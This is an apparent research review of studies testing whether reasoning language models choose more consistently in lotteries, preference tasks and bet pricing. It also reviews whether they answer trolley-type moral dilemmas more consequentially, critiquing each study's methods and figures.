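Reasoning models are much less affected than their non-reasoning counterparts by the order of the options, by whether a lottery involves gains or losses, and usually by a request for an explanation. The advantage shrinks when the new version of a question requires a different kind of answer. For example, a model that chooses one bet over another will often put a higher price on the bet it turned down. More reasoning makes this less common but doesn't eliminate it. It is still unclear whether reasoning models stick more closely to the general principles they endorse.

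### Order, framing and explanations

Ge and colleagues measure explanation consistency in the same way as order consistency. It is 1 minus the gap between the highest and lowest p across the three instructions, averaged over questions, where p is the share of replies that pick a given option. Their formula for frame consistency is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Suppose a model takes a gamble in 90% of replies when it may only give a letter, 60% when it must add a sentence, and 80% when it must add mathematics. Its explanation consistency on that question is 1 − (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.7. If it takes a gamble 90% of the time for gains and 20% for losses, its frame consistency is 1 − |0.9 − 0.8| = 0.9.

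The commercial reasoning models did far better on all three measures. Order made almost no difference to them but strongly affected the conversational models, which were also sensitive to the frame and to the request for an explanation. Nearly all the models were fairly decisive, so the conversational models tended to answer any one version of a question steadily, not just at random, but their answers changed between versions.

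Ge and colleagues were surprised that order and framing had similarly little effect on people and the reasoning models. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because p for the human participants is the share of people who chose an option. If half of a group always gambles and the other half never does, p is 0.5 for both gains and losses, and the group scores a perfect 1 for frame consistency. But each person would score 0, because nobody reversed their choice between gains and losses.

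The reasoning models' high scores mostly follow from their preference for the higher expected value, since a model that always chose it would score 1 on all three measures. The scores therefore can't show whether a reasoning model would be equally consistent on a question with no right answer.

Most conversational models moved closer to expected value when asked to explain their choices in one sentence, but often moved back when asked to explain them mathematically. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from expected value in both cases. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly changed. But Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted as most conversational models did, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think changed considerably when asked for a mathematical explanation.

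Ge and colleagues suggest that asking a conversational model for mathematics may only make its answer longer. The order in which the model writes its answer could also matter, but they did not test this. The prompts ask for a letter "plus" an explanation. If a conversational model writes the letter first, its calculation comes too late to affect the choice, whereas a reasoning model has already done its thinking before it writes the letter.

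The exact wording of the prompt mattered less. With three different opening phrases, the choices of four reasoning models still had an average correlation of 0.91 with one another, compared with 0.31 between reasoning and conversational models.

### Stated odds and lists of past payoffs

Most questions in this study showed each lottery as a list of past payoffs. For example, an 80% chance of $5,000 could appear as 20 payoffs, 16 of $5,000 and four of zero. People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience, but the models read the whole list at once and didn't draw from the lotteries themselves.

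All the commercial models followed expected value less closely with lists than with stated odds. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also changed considerably, though they generally stayed closer to expected value than the open conversational models. The table shows the fitted β, which measures how strongly a difference in worth between two lotteries affects the choice.

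| Model | Gains, stated odds | Gains, list | Losses, stated odds | Losses, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 460 | 802 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 1,000 | 711 | 346 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 181 | 11 | 149 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 147 | 857 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 2.6 | 42 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 7 | 403 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 726 | 668 | 1,000 | 585 |
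| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 56 | 17 | 0.01 | 2.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 215 | 4.8 | 121 | 1.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost nearly all of its sensitivity to the difference in worth when it had to work out the odds from a list. Its specialized training in mathematics evidently helped only when the prompt included the odds.

In Olmo 3 7B Think, by contrast, β stayed high, but σ fell from 1.33 to 0.73 and γ from 1.16 to 0.71. With the old values, the model favours an 80% chance of $5,000 over a sure $3,500. With the new values, the sure amount is worth about 13% more than the gamble. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the new σ runs from 0.47 to 1.11). If they are roughly right, the model answers decisively in both formats but prefers a different option in each.

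The lists also help to settle the risk attitude of the best reasoning models, which was unclear from the questions with stated odds. With lists, R1's σ and γ are 0.99 and 1.00, and GPT-5.1's are 1.01 and 0.99, all with narrow intervals and very close to exact risk neutrality. The estimates are probably more precise because the frequencies vary from list to list, so the questions cover many more combinations of odds than the three original pairs.

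People's choices moved closer to expected value with lists, while the models' choices moved further from it. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the lists were probably not difficult because of the length of the text.

### Tests of the axioms

Tak and colleagues tested models with and without thinking on the four axioms. To test completeness, they asked each question twice, swapping the options the second time, and counted a failure if the model called the options incomparable or changed its choice. To test transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options.

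The questions covered ethics as well as money. One set of three compared telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that results in a death, and staying silent, which also results in a death.

Thinking models satisfied the axioms more often than non-thinking models, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to use non-thinking models in economic settings, because they often fail even these basic requirements.

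The four scores need different baselines, however. Without the "Indifferent" option, a model that chose at random would pass the completeness test half the time and the transitivity test three quarters of the time, since only two of the eight possible sets of pairwise choices among three options are cycles.

The transitivity test can also miss a model that chooses only by the order of the options. In the prompts about lying, a model that always answers "A" would choose the lie over the truth, silence over the truth, and the lie over silence, which is a transitive ranking. The completeness test swaps the options, so it would catch such a model.

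A model that always answered "Indifferent" would also never produce a cycle, and thinking models sometimes give this answer to questions about money. For example, Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about interest rates before answering "Indifferent" to a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. Some of the thinking models' compliance may therefore reflect a tendency to avoid stating a preference.

Some changes to the prompt still affect a model's choices when thinking is on. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it almost never gambled, even with thinking on, and milder wording didn't reliably weaken the effect. When they told it to pretend to be angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble had the lower expected value. This kind of prompting reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly.

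This is partly obedience, since the prompt tells the model to play a frightened or angry person. But the result also suggests why reasoning helps with some changes to the question and not others. The order of two lotteries doesn't affect their expected values, so a model that calculates those values can ignore the order. A model told to be afraid can treat the fear as a new consideration and use its reasoning to justify the safe choice.

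### Choices among real tasks

Many choices, such as which of two questions a model would rather answer, can't be settled by calculation. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 900 pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora, and 720 pairs of professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. For each pair, the model had to choose one option and then answer it or begin work on it. The researchers randomized the order of the options.

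The models had clear preferences, many of which they shared. They preferred explaining concepts, for example, and avoided recommending products and making ethical judgments. More capable models had fewer preference cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67.

Position bias explains part of this. If a model always picks the first option and the options are shuffled, its choices are effectively random, and about a quarter of its triples will be cycles. When Wang and colleagues removed the six models with a strong position bias on the Quora questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened more, from −0.65 to −0.43, and was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation after similar filtering was only −0.25 (p = 0.42).

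Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for judging how far someone can rely on a model's choices. The filtered results are more relevant to whether more capable models have better-ordered preferences about the tasks themselves, but they are inconclusive.

Wang and colleagues report position bias, but not cycle rates, separately for models that reason and models that don't. They measure the bias in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A bias of 200 points means that a model picks its favoured position about 76% of the time when it otherwise has no preference between the options. On the Quora questions, the average bias was 94 points for the 11 models that always or sometimes think first, and 230 for the nine that don't. On the professional tasks, the averages were 101 and 417, which correspond to picking the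 favoured position 64% and 92% of the time.

The thinking models in this sample are also more capable on average, which could explain some of the difference. The first three rows of this table therefore compare models with nearly equal scores on the capability index, shown in brackets. The last row compares the two DeepSeek models, which share a base model. Biases are absolute values in Elo points.

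| Model without thinking | Questions | Tasks | Model with thinking | Questions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (23) | 244 | 716 | gpt-oss-120b (24) | 95 | 346 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37) | 263 | 639 | Qwen3.5 27B (37) | 49 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (46) | 34 | 320 | GPT-5.2 (47) | 17 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (16) | 374 | 5 | DeepSeek-R1 (27) | 165 | 55 |

In the first three rows, the thinking model has a smaller bias on both sets, so capability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But these models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. In the more closely matched DeepSeek pair, R1 has less than half of V3's bias on questions, but it has a small bias on tasks, where V3 has almost none.

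Still, this is better evidence of consistency than the lottery results, because no correct answer would automatically make a model consistent. Wang and colleagues suggest that thinking first lets a model consider both options more fully.

In another experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same job. They picked the short version more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This gap grew with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always think and 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that never do.

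The more capable thinking models chose shorter tedious jobs and longer creative ones, while non-thinking models' choices varied with capability mainly for tedious jobs. With nine models in each group, this is only weak evidence that the two kinds of model differ in what they prefer.

### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a safer bet over a riskier one but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. In a preregistered 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 answered similar questions.

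The experiment used 28 pairs of bets. Each pair had a safer bet, with a good chance of a small prize, and a riskier bet, with a smaller chance of a larger prize. In some pairs the two bets had nearly equal expected values, and in others one bet was modestly better. In eight further pairs, one bet was plainly better.

Each model answered three questions in separate prompts, with no memory between them: which bet it preferred, what it would sell the safer one for, and what it would sell the riskier one for. With three formats, each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, and ten repetitions, the total was 36 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 25,920 calls.

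Let c be the share of replies that choose the safer bet, and v the share of price comparisons that put the safer bet higher, with ties counted as half. Then

inconsistency = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers cases where the model chooses the safer bet but prices the riskier one higher, which is the usual human pattern. The second covers the reverse. If a model chooses the safer bet in 80% of replies, c is 0.8. If it prices the safer bet higher in 30% of comparisons and prices the two equally in another 10%, v is 0.35, because ties count as half. The inconsistency is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

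Some of this could be random variation, since the choices and prices come from separate calls. But however the replies are matched, choices and prices can agree on the safer bet in at most 35% of cases and on the riskier bet in at most 20%, so they must disagree in at least 45%. In general, the share of cases that disagree is at least |c − v|.

These are the averages across the four models for the main format:

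| Measure | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chooses safer bet, prices riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses riskier bet, prices safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lower bound | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The models' inconsistency is mostly systematic, and at both settings it is mainly in the same direction as people's. A model that answered at random would have an inconsistency of 50%, close to the figure for the lowest setting, but its lower bound would be zero.

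More reasoning cut total inconsistency by 17.7 percentage points, but the lower bound by only 7.1. The other 10.6 points, about 60% of the improvement, came from inconsistency that random variation could explain. So the models' answers mainly became steadier, and their choices and prices agreed only somewhat better.

All four models chose more consistently when the question was asked differently, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least. They were rarely inconsistent when one bet was clearly better, so they could compare bets in simple cases. Their inconsistencies arose mainly when they had to weigh a higher probability against a larger prize.

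The treatment of ties may exaggerate the remaining inconsistency. Suppose two bets have equal expected value and a model gives them the same price but always chooses the safer one. This is coherent, yet c is 1 and v is 0.5, so both the inconsistency and its lower bound are 50%. The experiment counted prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, and recent models tend to take the safe option when expected values are equal. But ties can't explain all of the inconsistency, because the models often priced the riskier bet strictly higher after choosing the safer one.

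A common explanation for the human pattern is that asking people to price a bet draws their attention to the size of the prize, while asking them to choose between bets draws it to the chance of winning. The models may also have learned the pattern from texts about this well-known effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The study also can't show what reasoning training does, because it compares two settings of the same model, and a company's reasoning setting may change several things at once. But it does show that consistent choices and consistent prices don't always go together. The price of a bet, unlike the price of a mug, can be calculated from the prompt. A model that used expected value both to choose and to price bets would never reverse its preference when one bet was clearly worth more. Even at the highest reasoning setting, these models did not reliably use expected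 value for both tasks.

### General principles and particular cases

Researchers can also ask about a particular case instead of a general principle. They call answers about principles "stated preferences" and answers about cases "revealed preferences", although the cases are often imaginary. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and then tested the same principles in concrete scenarios. Between the two sets of questions, the share of answers that followed a given principle changed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

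Some of the differences between general and concrete answers aren't inconsistencies, because a model can describe people in general one way and choose differently in a role. For example, one general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the concrete version tells the model to choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". Gu and colleagues also didn't pair reasoning models with non-reasoning ones.

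The measured gap between how a model ranks values and how it chooses in dilemmas depends heavily on which answers it may give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which these values conflict, ranked the values by how often the models favored them, and correlated this ranking with the one from the direct comparisons. In some versions the model had to choose one of the two options, while in others it could also answer "equal" or "depends".

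The correlation between models' answers to the general questions and their choices in the dilemmas varied widely when they had to pick a side in both. When they could decline in the general questions only, the correlation rose for many models, from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Mahajan and colleagues explain that letting models decline there removes weak preferences from the stated ranking. But when models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some declined so often that few choices were left to rank.

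Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions and told it to follow that order. This rarely made the models' choices more consistent with their stated values, and the Claude models became less consistent.

The study compared models of different capability, not reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. More capable models had a smaller gap when neutral answers were allowed only in the general questions (rank correlation 0.58 across 16 models). With the other two protocols, the correlations were −0.2 and −0.04, neither significant. A comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models could also depend on the protocol, so it would need to use all three.

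## Do they give more consequentialist answers to moral dilemmas?

Reasoning models give more consequentialist answers to some dilemmas, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the wording of the question. Nearly every recent model, whether or not it reasons first, would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. OpenAI's reasoning models are more likely than GPT-4o to choose to push someone in front of the trolley to save the five, mostly when the prompt describes the scene in full. With other wordings, they often refuse to answer. Turning thinking on within a single model changes few of its moral verdicts.

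### The lever and the footbridge

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In the version researchers usually give to language models, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, which comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's work in the 1970s, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

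Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends only on its outcomes. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Deontology is the view that some actions, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even if they lead to a better outcome.

Both dilemmas set five deaths against one, so someone who only counts deaths will both pull the lever and push. Many deontologists would also pull the lever, because it redirects an existing threat and the one death is a side effect. Pushing is hard to reconcile with deontology because it uses a person's body as the means of rescue.

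The lever case is also a poor way to tell models apart, because they tend to give the same answer. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave 27 trolley cases to 14 models, some of them reasoning models. Every model chose to pull the lever in the original case. Of about 15 million public votes on the same case, 73% were for pulling it.

The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that people's utilitarian judgments come from slower, more deliberate thinking, and their deontological ones from emotional reactions. If deliberation itself favours utilitarian judgments, a model trained to deliberate might give more consequentialist answers than its non-reasoning counterpart.

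### GPT-4o and o1-mini

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, tested this idea on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o1-mini. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests per dilemma. For the first dilemma, they wrote "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. For the second, they asked in the same way about pushing the person off the bridge.

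| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Lever, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

An evasive reply discusses how hard the dilemma is without choosing, while a refusal only declines to help. Excluding refusals, about 60% of o1-mini's replies said yes to pushing, and none of GPT-4o's did. Pfeffer and colleagues call o1-mini's answers decisively more utilitarian and see clear evidence of a systematic shift. They acknowledge that they tested only two dilemmas, with one wording of each, on models from one company.

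Their choice of reasoning model may have mattered. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and measured how much a group's size raised its chance of being spared. In most of the GPT-4o family, the effect was about 0.7, close to the human figure. The effect was similar for the full-size reasoning model o1, but for o1-mini it was about 1, the maximum. So o1-mini's strong preference for saving more people may be peculiar to that model.

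A model can give consequentialist answers without reasoning training. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim found that the older GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian" on trolley-type dilemmas and essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds.

### Four wordings of each question

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (March 2026), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich repeated the experiment with two models that answer directly, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, and o3-mini is its closest successor. On the original lever prompt, GPT-4o and o3-mini again differed, saying yes in 30.3% and 100% of replies, but GPT-4o-mini also said yes in 99.2%. On the footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused to answer 88.5% of the time and said yes only 3.4% of the time, far below o1-mini's 40.1%.

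Himmelreich then tried other wordings, with 100 replies for each. One changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". Another described the scene instead of naming the dilemma, and a third asked whether the act was "morally permissible" instead of whether "I" should do it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" replies, with evasions and refusals combined in brackets where there were any.

| Dilemma and model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible" |
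|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Lever, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

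In the lever dilemma, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappears when the prompt describes the scene or asks what is permissible. All four models then answer yes at least 94% of the time. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning makes answers to this dilemma less sensitive to wording but not more utilitarian.

GPT-4o-mini's near-perfect scores on the lever question are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. In a further version of the question, "Yes" meant leaving the lever alone, and GPT-4o-mini still said yes 91% of the time, while the two reasoning models never did. The tendency isn't universal, since GPT-4o-mini almost always said no when asked whether "I" should push.

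The footbridge results partly support Pfeffer and colleagues. When the prompt described the scene, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while neither non-reasoning model ever did. But with the "permissible" wording, GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing in 92% of replies, well above the rate for either reasoning model, and o3's rate fell to 9%.

The "permissible" question isn't quite equivalent to the others, because someone can consistently hold that a bystander may pull a lever without holding that the bystander should. GPT-4o-mini's answers about pushing are consistent with such a view, but also with its tendency to say yes. A footbridge version with the meaning of "yes" reversed could have distinguished these explanations, but Himmelreich didn't run one.

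The description may matter so much for o3-mini and o3 because it states the five deaths and the one death in the prompt. Reasoning models also followed expected value most closely when the prompt stated every number. But the original prompt also asks for a death count, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Refusals and a change within nine days

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low "yes" rate on the original lever prompt to safety training, which makes the model less likely to advise a user on who should die. The 69% of replies without a clear answer support this explanation. Most were long, opened with an apology, and then discussed the ethics without choosing.

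Refusals can't explain the whole difference, though. Of the clear replies to that prompt, 14 were yes and 17 were no, whereas all 100 replies to the version that described the problem were yes. When Himmelreich asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o gave a clear answer 97% of the time, and 59% of its replies were "no". The model apparently answers differently when given only the problem's name, even when it doesn't refuse.

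This sensitivity to wording is older than reasoning models. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the chatbot argued for sacrificing one person to save five in some conversations and against it in others, when asked differently worded versions of the same question.

The reasoning models refused to answer the footbridge dilemma so often that what they would have said is mostly unknown. With the original wording, o3-mini gave 2 yes, 12 no and 86 refusals, so the true share of "yes" could be anywhere from 2% to 88%, depending on how it would have answered when it refused. Swapping the order to "No or Yes" lowered refusals by 34 points, raised "no" by 34 points and left "yes" unchanged, which suggests that the true share is closer to 2%. Safety filters can also misfire. Himmelreich found that in 28 of o1-mini's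 replies to the original footbridge wording, the model had mistaken the question for a real crisis and directed the user to mental health resources.

GPT-4o's answers to the original lever prompt also changed between sessions, and nobody has explained why. It answered yes in 30.3% of 1,000 replies on March 5, but in only 14% of 100 replies on March 14, with the same model version, prompt and settings. With 100 replies, chance would usually account for a difference of up to about nine points, so this drop is too large to dismiss. The rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the first session. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or another part of the system that delivers the model's answers, but he didn't record the code that could have identified such a change.

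Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o gave a clear answer. Of its clear replies, 57% were "yes" in Pfeffer and colleagues' data, 59% on March 5, and 45% on March 14, when it gave only 31 clear replies. This fits a change in refusals better than a change in moral views. It also means two models tested on different days can give different answers for reasons unrelated to their training.

Answers to the described footbridge dilemma remain the best evidence in this experiment that reasoning models are more consequentialist. These answers come from four models made by one company, and GPT-4o and o3 differ in much more than reasoning.

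### The same models with thinking on and off

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared each of five recent models with itself, with thinking off and on. This can show the effect of thinking but not of reasoning training. For Gemini 3 Flash, "off" means the minimal setting, because Google doesn't let users turn its thinking off completely.

The 100 scenarios included 15 trolley-type problems, 25 on moral values such as loyalty and purity, 20 in pairs that differed in wording, 30 in sets of three that varied a person's background, and 10 on current issues such as predictive policing. For each scenario, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict and picked the ethical framework behind it from six options, including utilitarian and deontological. Madur asked each question three times in each mode and compared the majority answers.

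The table shows how often they changed, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column gives the number of sets, out of ten, in which changing the person's background changed the verdict.

| Model | Thinking tokens per reply | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Inconsistent sets, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% (0–3) | 9% (4–15) | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% (2–11) | 11% (5–18) | 2 → 1 |
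| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% (0–3) | 10% (4–16) | 1 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% (3–14) | 19% (12–27) | 3 → 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% (4–15) | 15% (8–22) | 2 → 1 |

Thinking changed at most 9% of a model's verdicts, and changed the framework more often than the verdict in all five models. Some of these changes are probably noise, because even within one mode, the three replies disagreed on the verdict in up to seven of the 100 scenarios and on the framework in four to 22. Madur doesn't report how many changes two runs in the same mode would have produced.

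A changed verdict isn't necessarily more consequentialist, either, because many of the scenarios, such as those about desecrating a flag, don't set a better outcome against a moral rule as the footbridge dilemma does. The frameworks the models named are more informative, but they didn't change in a consistent direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 called itself utilitarian in 43% of replies without thinking and 48% with it. GPT-5.5 named both utilitarianism and deontology slightly more often with thinking, and the other three models hardly changed. None of the individual shifts was statistically significant.

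The label is also only the model's self-report. Madur searched the thinking text for terms typical of moral theories, such as "greatest good" or "categorical imperative", and checked whether they matched the chosen label. They matched at least 90% of the time for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. For Claude they matched 24% of the time, but only 25 of 286 thinking texts contained any of the listed terms.

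Qwen3.5 used 80 times as many thinking tokens as Claude, which averaged 33, about a sentence or two. Claude's verdicts may have been stable only because it used so few. But length alone doesn't determine the effect, since Gemini used more than six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts.

Every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs, with thinking off or on. Claude and DeepSeek went from ten consistent pairs to nine when thinking was on. GPT-4o, by contrast, jumped from 14% to 100%. The models Madur tested are newer, and they all received a full scenario and the same structured form, which removes the differences in format that affected GPT-4o most.

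With thinking, inconsistency across people's backgrounds fell in three models and rose in none. This looks like a clearer benefit, though the largest fall, DeepSeek's, involves only two sets of scenarios. Some variants also changed more than a person's identity. In one set about taking food from a supermarket, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent with hungry children and a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not a middle-class professional who just didn't pay. Need is a reasonable ground for treating these cases differently, so equal verdicts wouldn't obviously be better.

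Madur also found that thinking didn't bring different models closer together across all 100 scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all agree and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.78 without thinking and 0.79 with it. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten (p = 0.026), but this isn't significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study. Some of the rise would be likely even if thinking had no effect, because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement, and chance disagreements tend to shrink when models are asked again. Similarly, with thinking, the models no longer all agreed on four of the 79 scenarios where they had all agreed without it.

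On the footbridge dilemma, one of the 21, four of the five models said that pushing was not permissible when answering without reasoning, and only Gemini allowed it. All five would pull the lever. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral dilemmas, also found that nearly all the models it tested avoided causing direct harm by default, even when this led to more harm overall. Explicit instructions could move many of them towards minimizing total harm, but they followed those instructions unevenly. To follow a rule against direct harm, a model only has to check the action itself, whereas to minimize harm it has to compare the outcomes of every option. Reasoning could help a model compare outcomes without making it more inclined to choose on that basis.

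Thinking can also strengthen a preference for fairness over outcomes. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had damaged their own health, for example by heavy drinking. The models could give the kidney to either patient or choose at random. Most human participants gave it to the patient who was less to blame, while the models usually chose at random. Hosseini and colleagues tested seven models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, most model families held the patient who had damaged their own health more responsible, but if anything they chose at random more often.

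A consequentialist would consider which patient would benefit more from the kidney, and a patient who is still drinking heavily might well benefit less. Choosing by lottery leaves this out, so the result fits poorly with the idea that more thinking generally pushes models towards the best outcome.

### Reasons before the choice and reasons after it

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) looked at the reasons models give as well as their choices. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. In one condition the model reasoned step by step before deciding, and in the other it decided first and then explained its choice.

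Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Saving the most lives or the person with the longest life ahead counted as consequentialist. Treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable or choosing at random counted as deontological. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, the classifier scored 0.82 out of 1 on a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels. They then computed

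gap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

which runs from −1 to +1. When the groups differed in size, they also measured what share of the extra lives at stake the model saved. A model that always saved the larger group would score 1, and one that always saved the smaller group would score 0.

| Order | Gap between kinds of reasons | Share of extra lives saved |
|---|---|---|
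| Decision, then explanation | 0.230 | 0.641 |
| Reasoning, then decision | 0.052 | 0.792 |

Samway and colleagues summarize this as deontological reasoning before a decision and consequentialist explanation after it, but the averages show a milder pattern. If every reason belonged to one of the two classes, the gap of 0.052 before the decision would mean that about 53% of the reasons were consequentialist, and the gap of 0.230 after it would mean about 62%. The reasoning before the decision did lean deontological in the dilemmas about gender, with a gap of −0.143.

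The models saved more lives when they reasoned first, but fewer of their reasons were about outcomes. This doesn't fit the view that equates deliberation with consequentialism, on which reasoning first should make both the choices and the reasons more consequentialist. A choice that looks consequentialist can evidently follow from other kinds of reasons. For instance, appeals to equality were more common in models that saved more lives, probably because if every life counts the same, five count for more than one.

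That example also shows a weakness in the classification, which treats counting everyone equally as deontological even though it is a basic premise of utilitarianism. This may make the reasoning before a decision look less consequentialist than it is. The two prompts also differed in wording as well as order. When told to write a "Scratchpad" after the decision, models kept writing it first, so the researchers renamed it "Reasoning" in that condition.

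Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning counterparts. They instructed the counterparts to reason step by step, so both models in each comparison reasoned before choosing.

| Counterpart → reasoning model | Gap between kinds of reasons | Share of extra lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | −0.09 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off → on | −0.04 → 0.13 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
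| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on | −0.23 → −0.01 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Distill Llama 8B | −0.08 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Distill Llama 70B | −0.12 → −0.09 | 0.74 → 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

The reasoning model chose to save the larger group more often in all six pairs and gave more consequentialist reasons in five. Both average differences are only just significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.041). Asking ordinary models to reason before answering also made them save the larger group more often, but it made their reasons less consequentialist.

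Samway and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make models better at weighing numbers. The two largest gains in lives saved are poor evidence for this, because DeepSeek made both R1 Distill models by fine-tuning Llama to imitate R1's answers rather than by reinforcement learning. The gain was at most 0.05 where the non-reasoning counterpart already saved more than 90% of the extra lives. The researchers also found that direct preference optimization made four open models save larger groups more often, so training on people's preferences can evidently have a similar effect to training for reasoning.

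These dilemmas resemble the lever version of the trolley problem more than the footbridge version. The car will hit one group whatever the model decides, so saving the larger group doesn't require using anyone as a means. The results show that reasoning models more reliably choose to save the larger group when no strong moral rule forbids it, but not that they would break such a rule.

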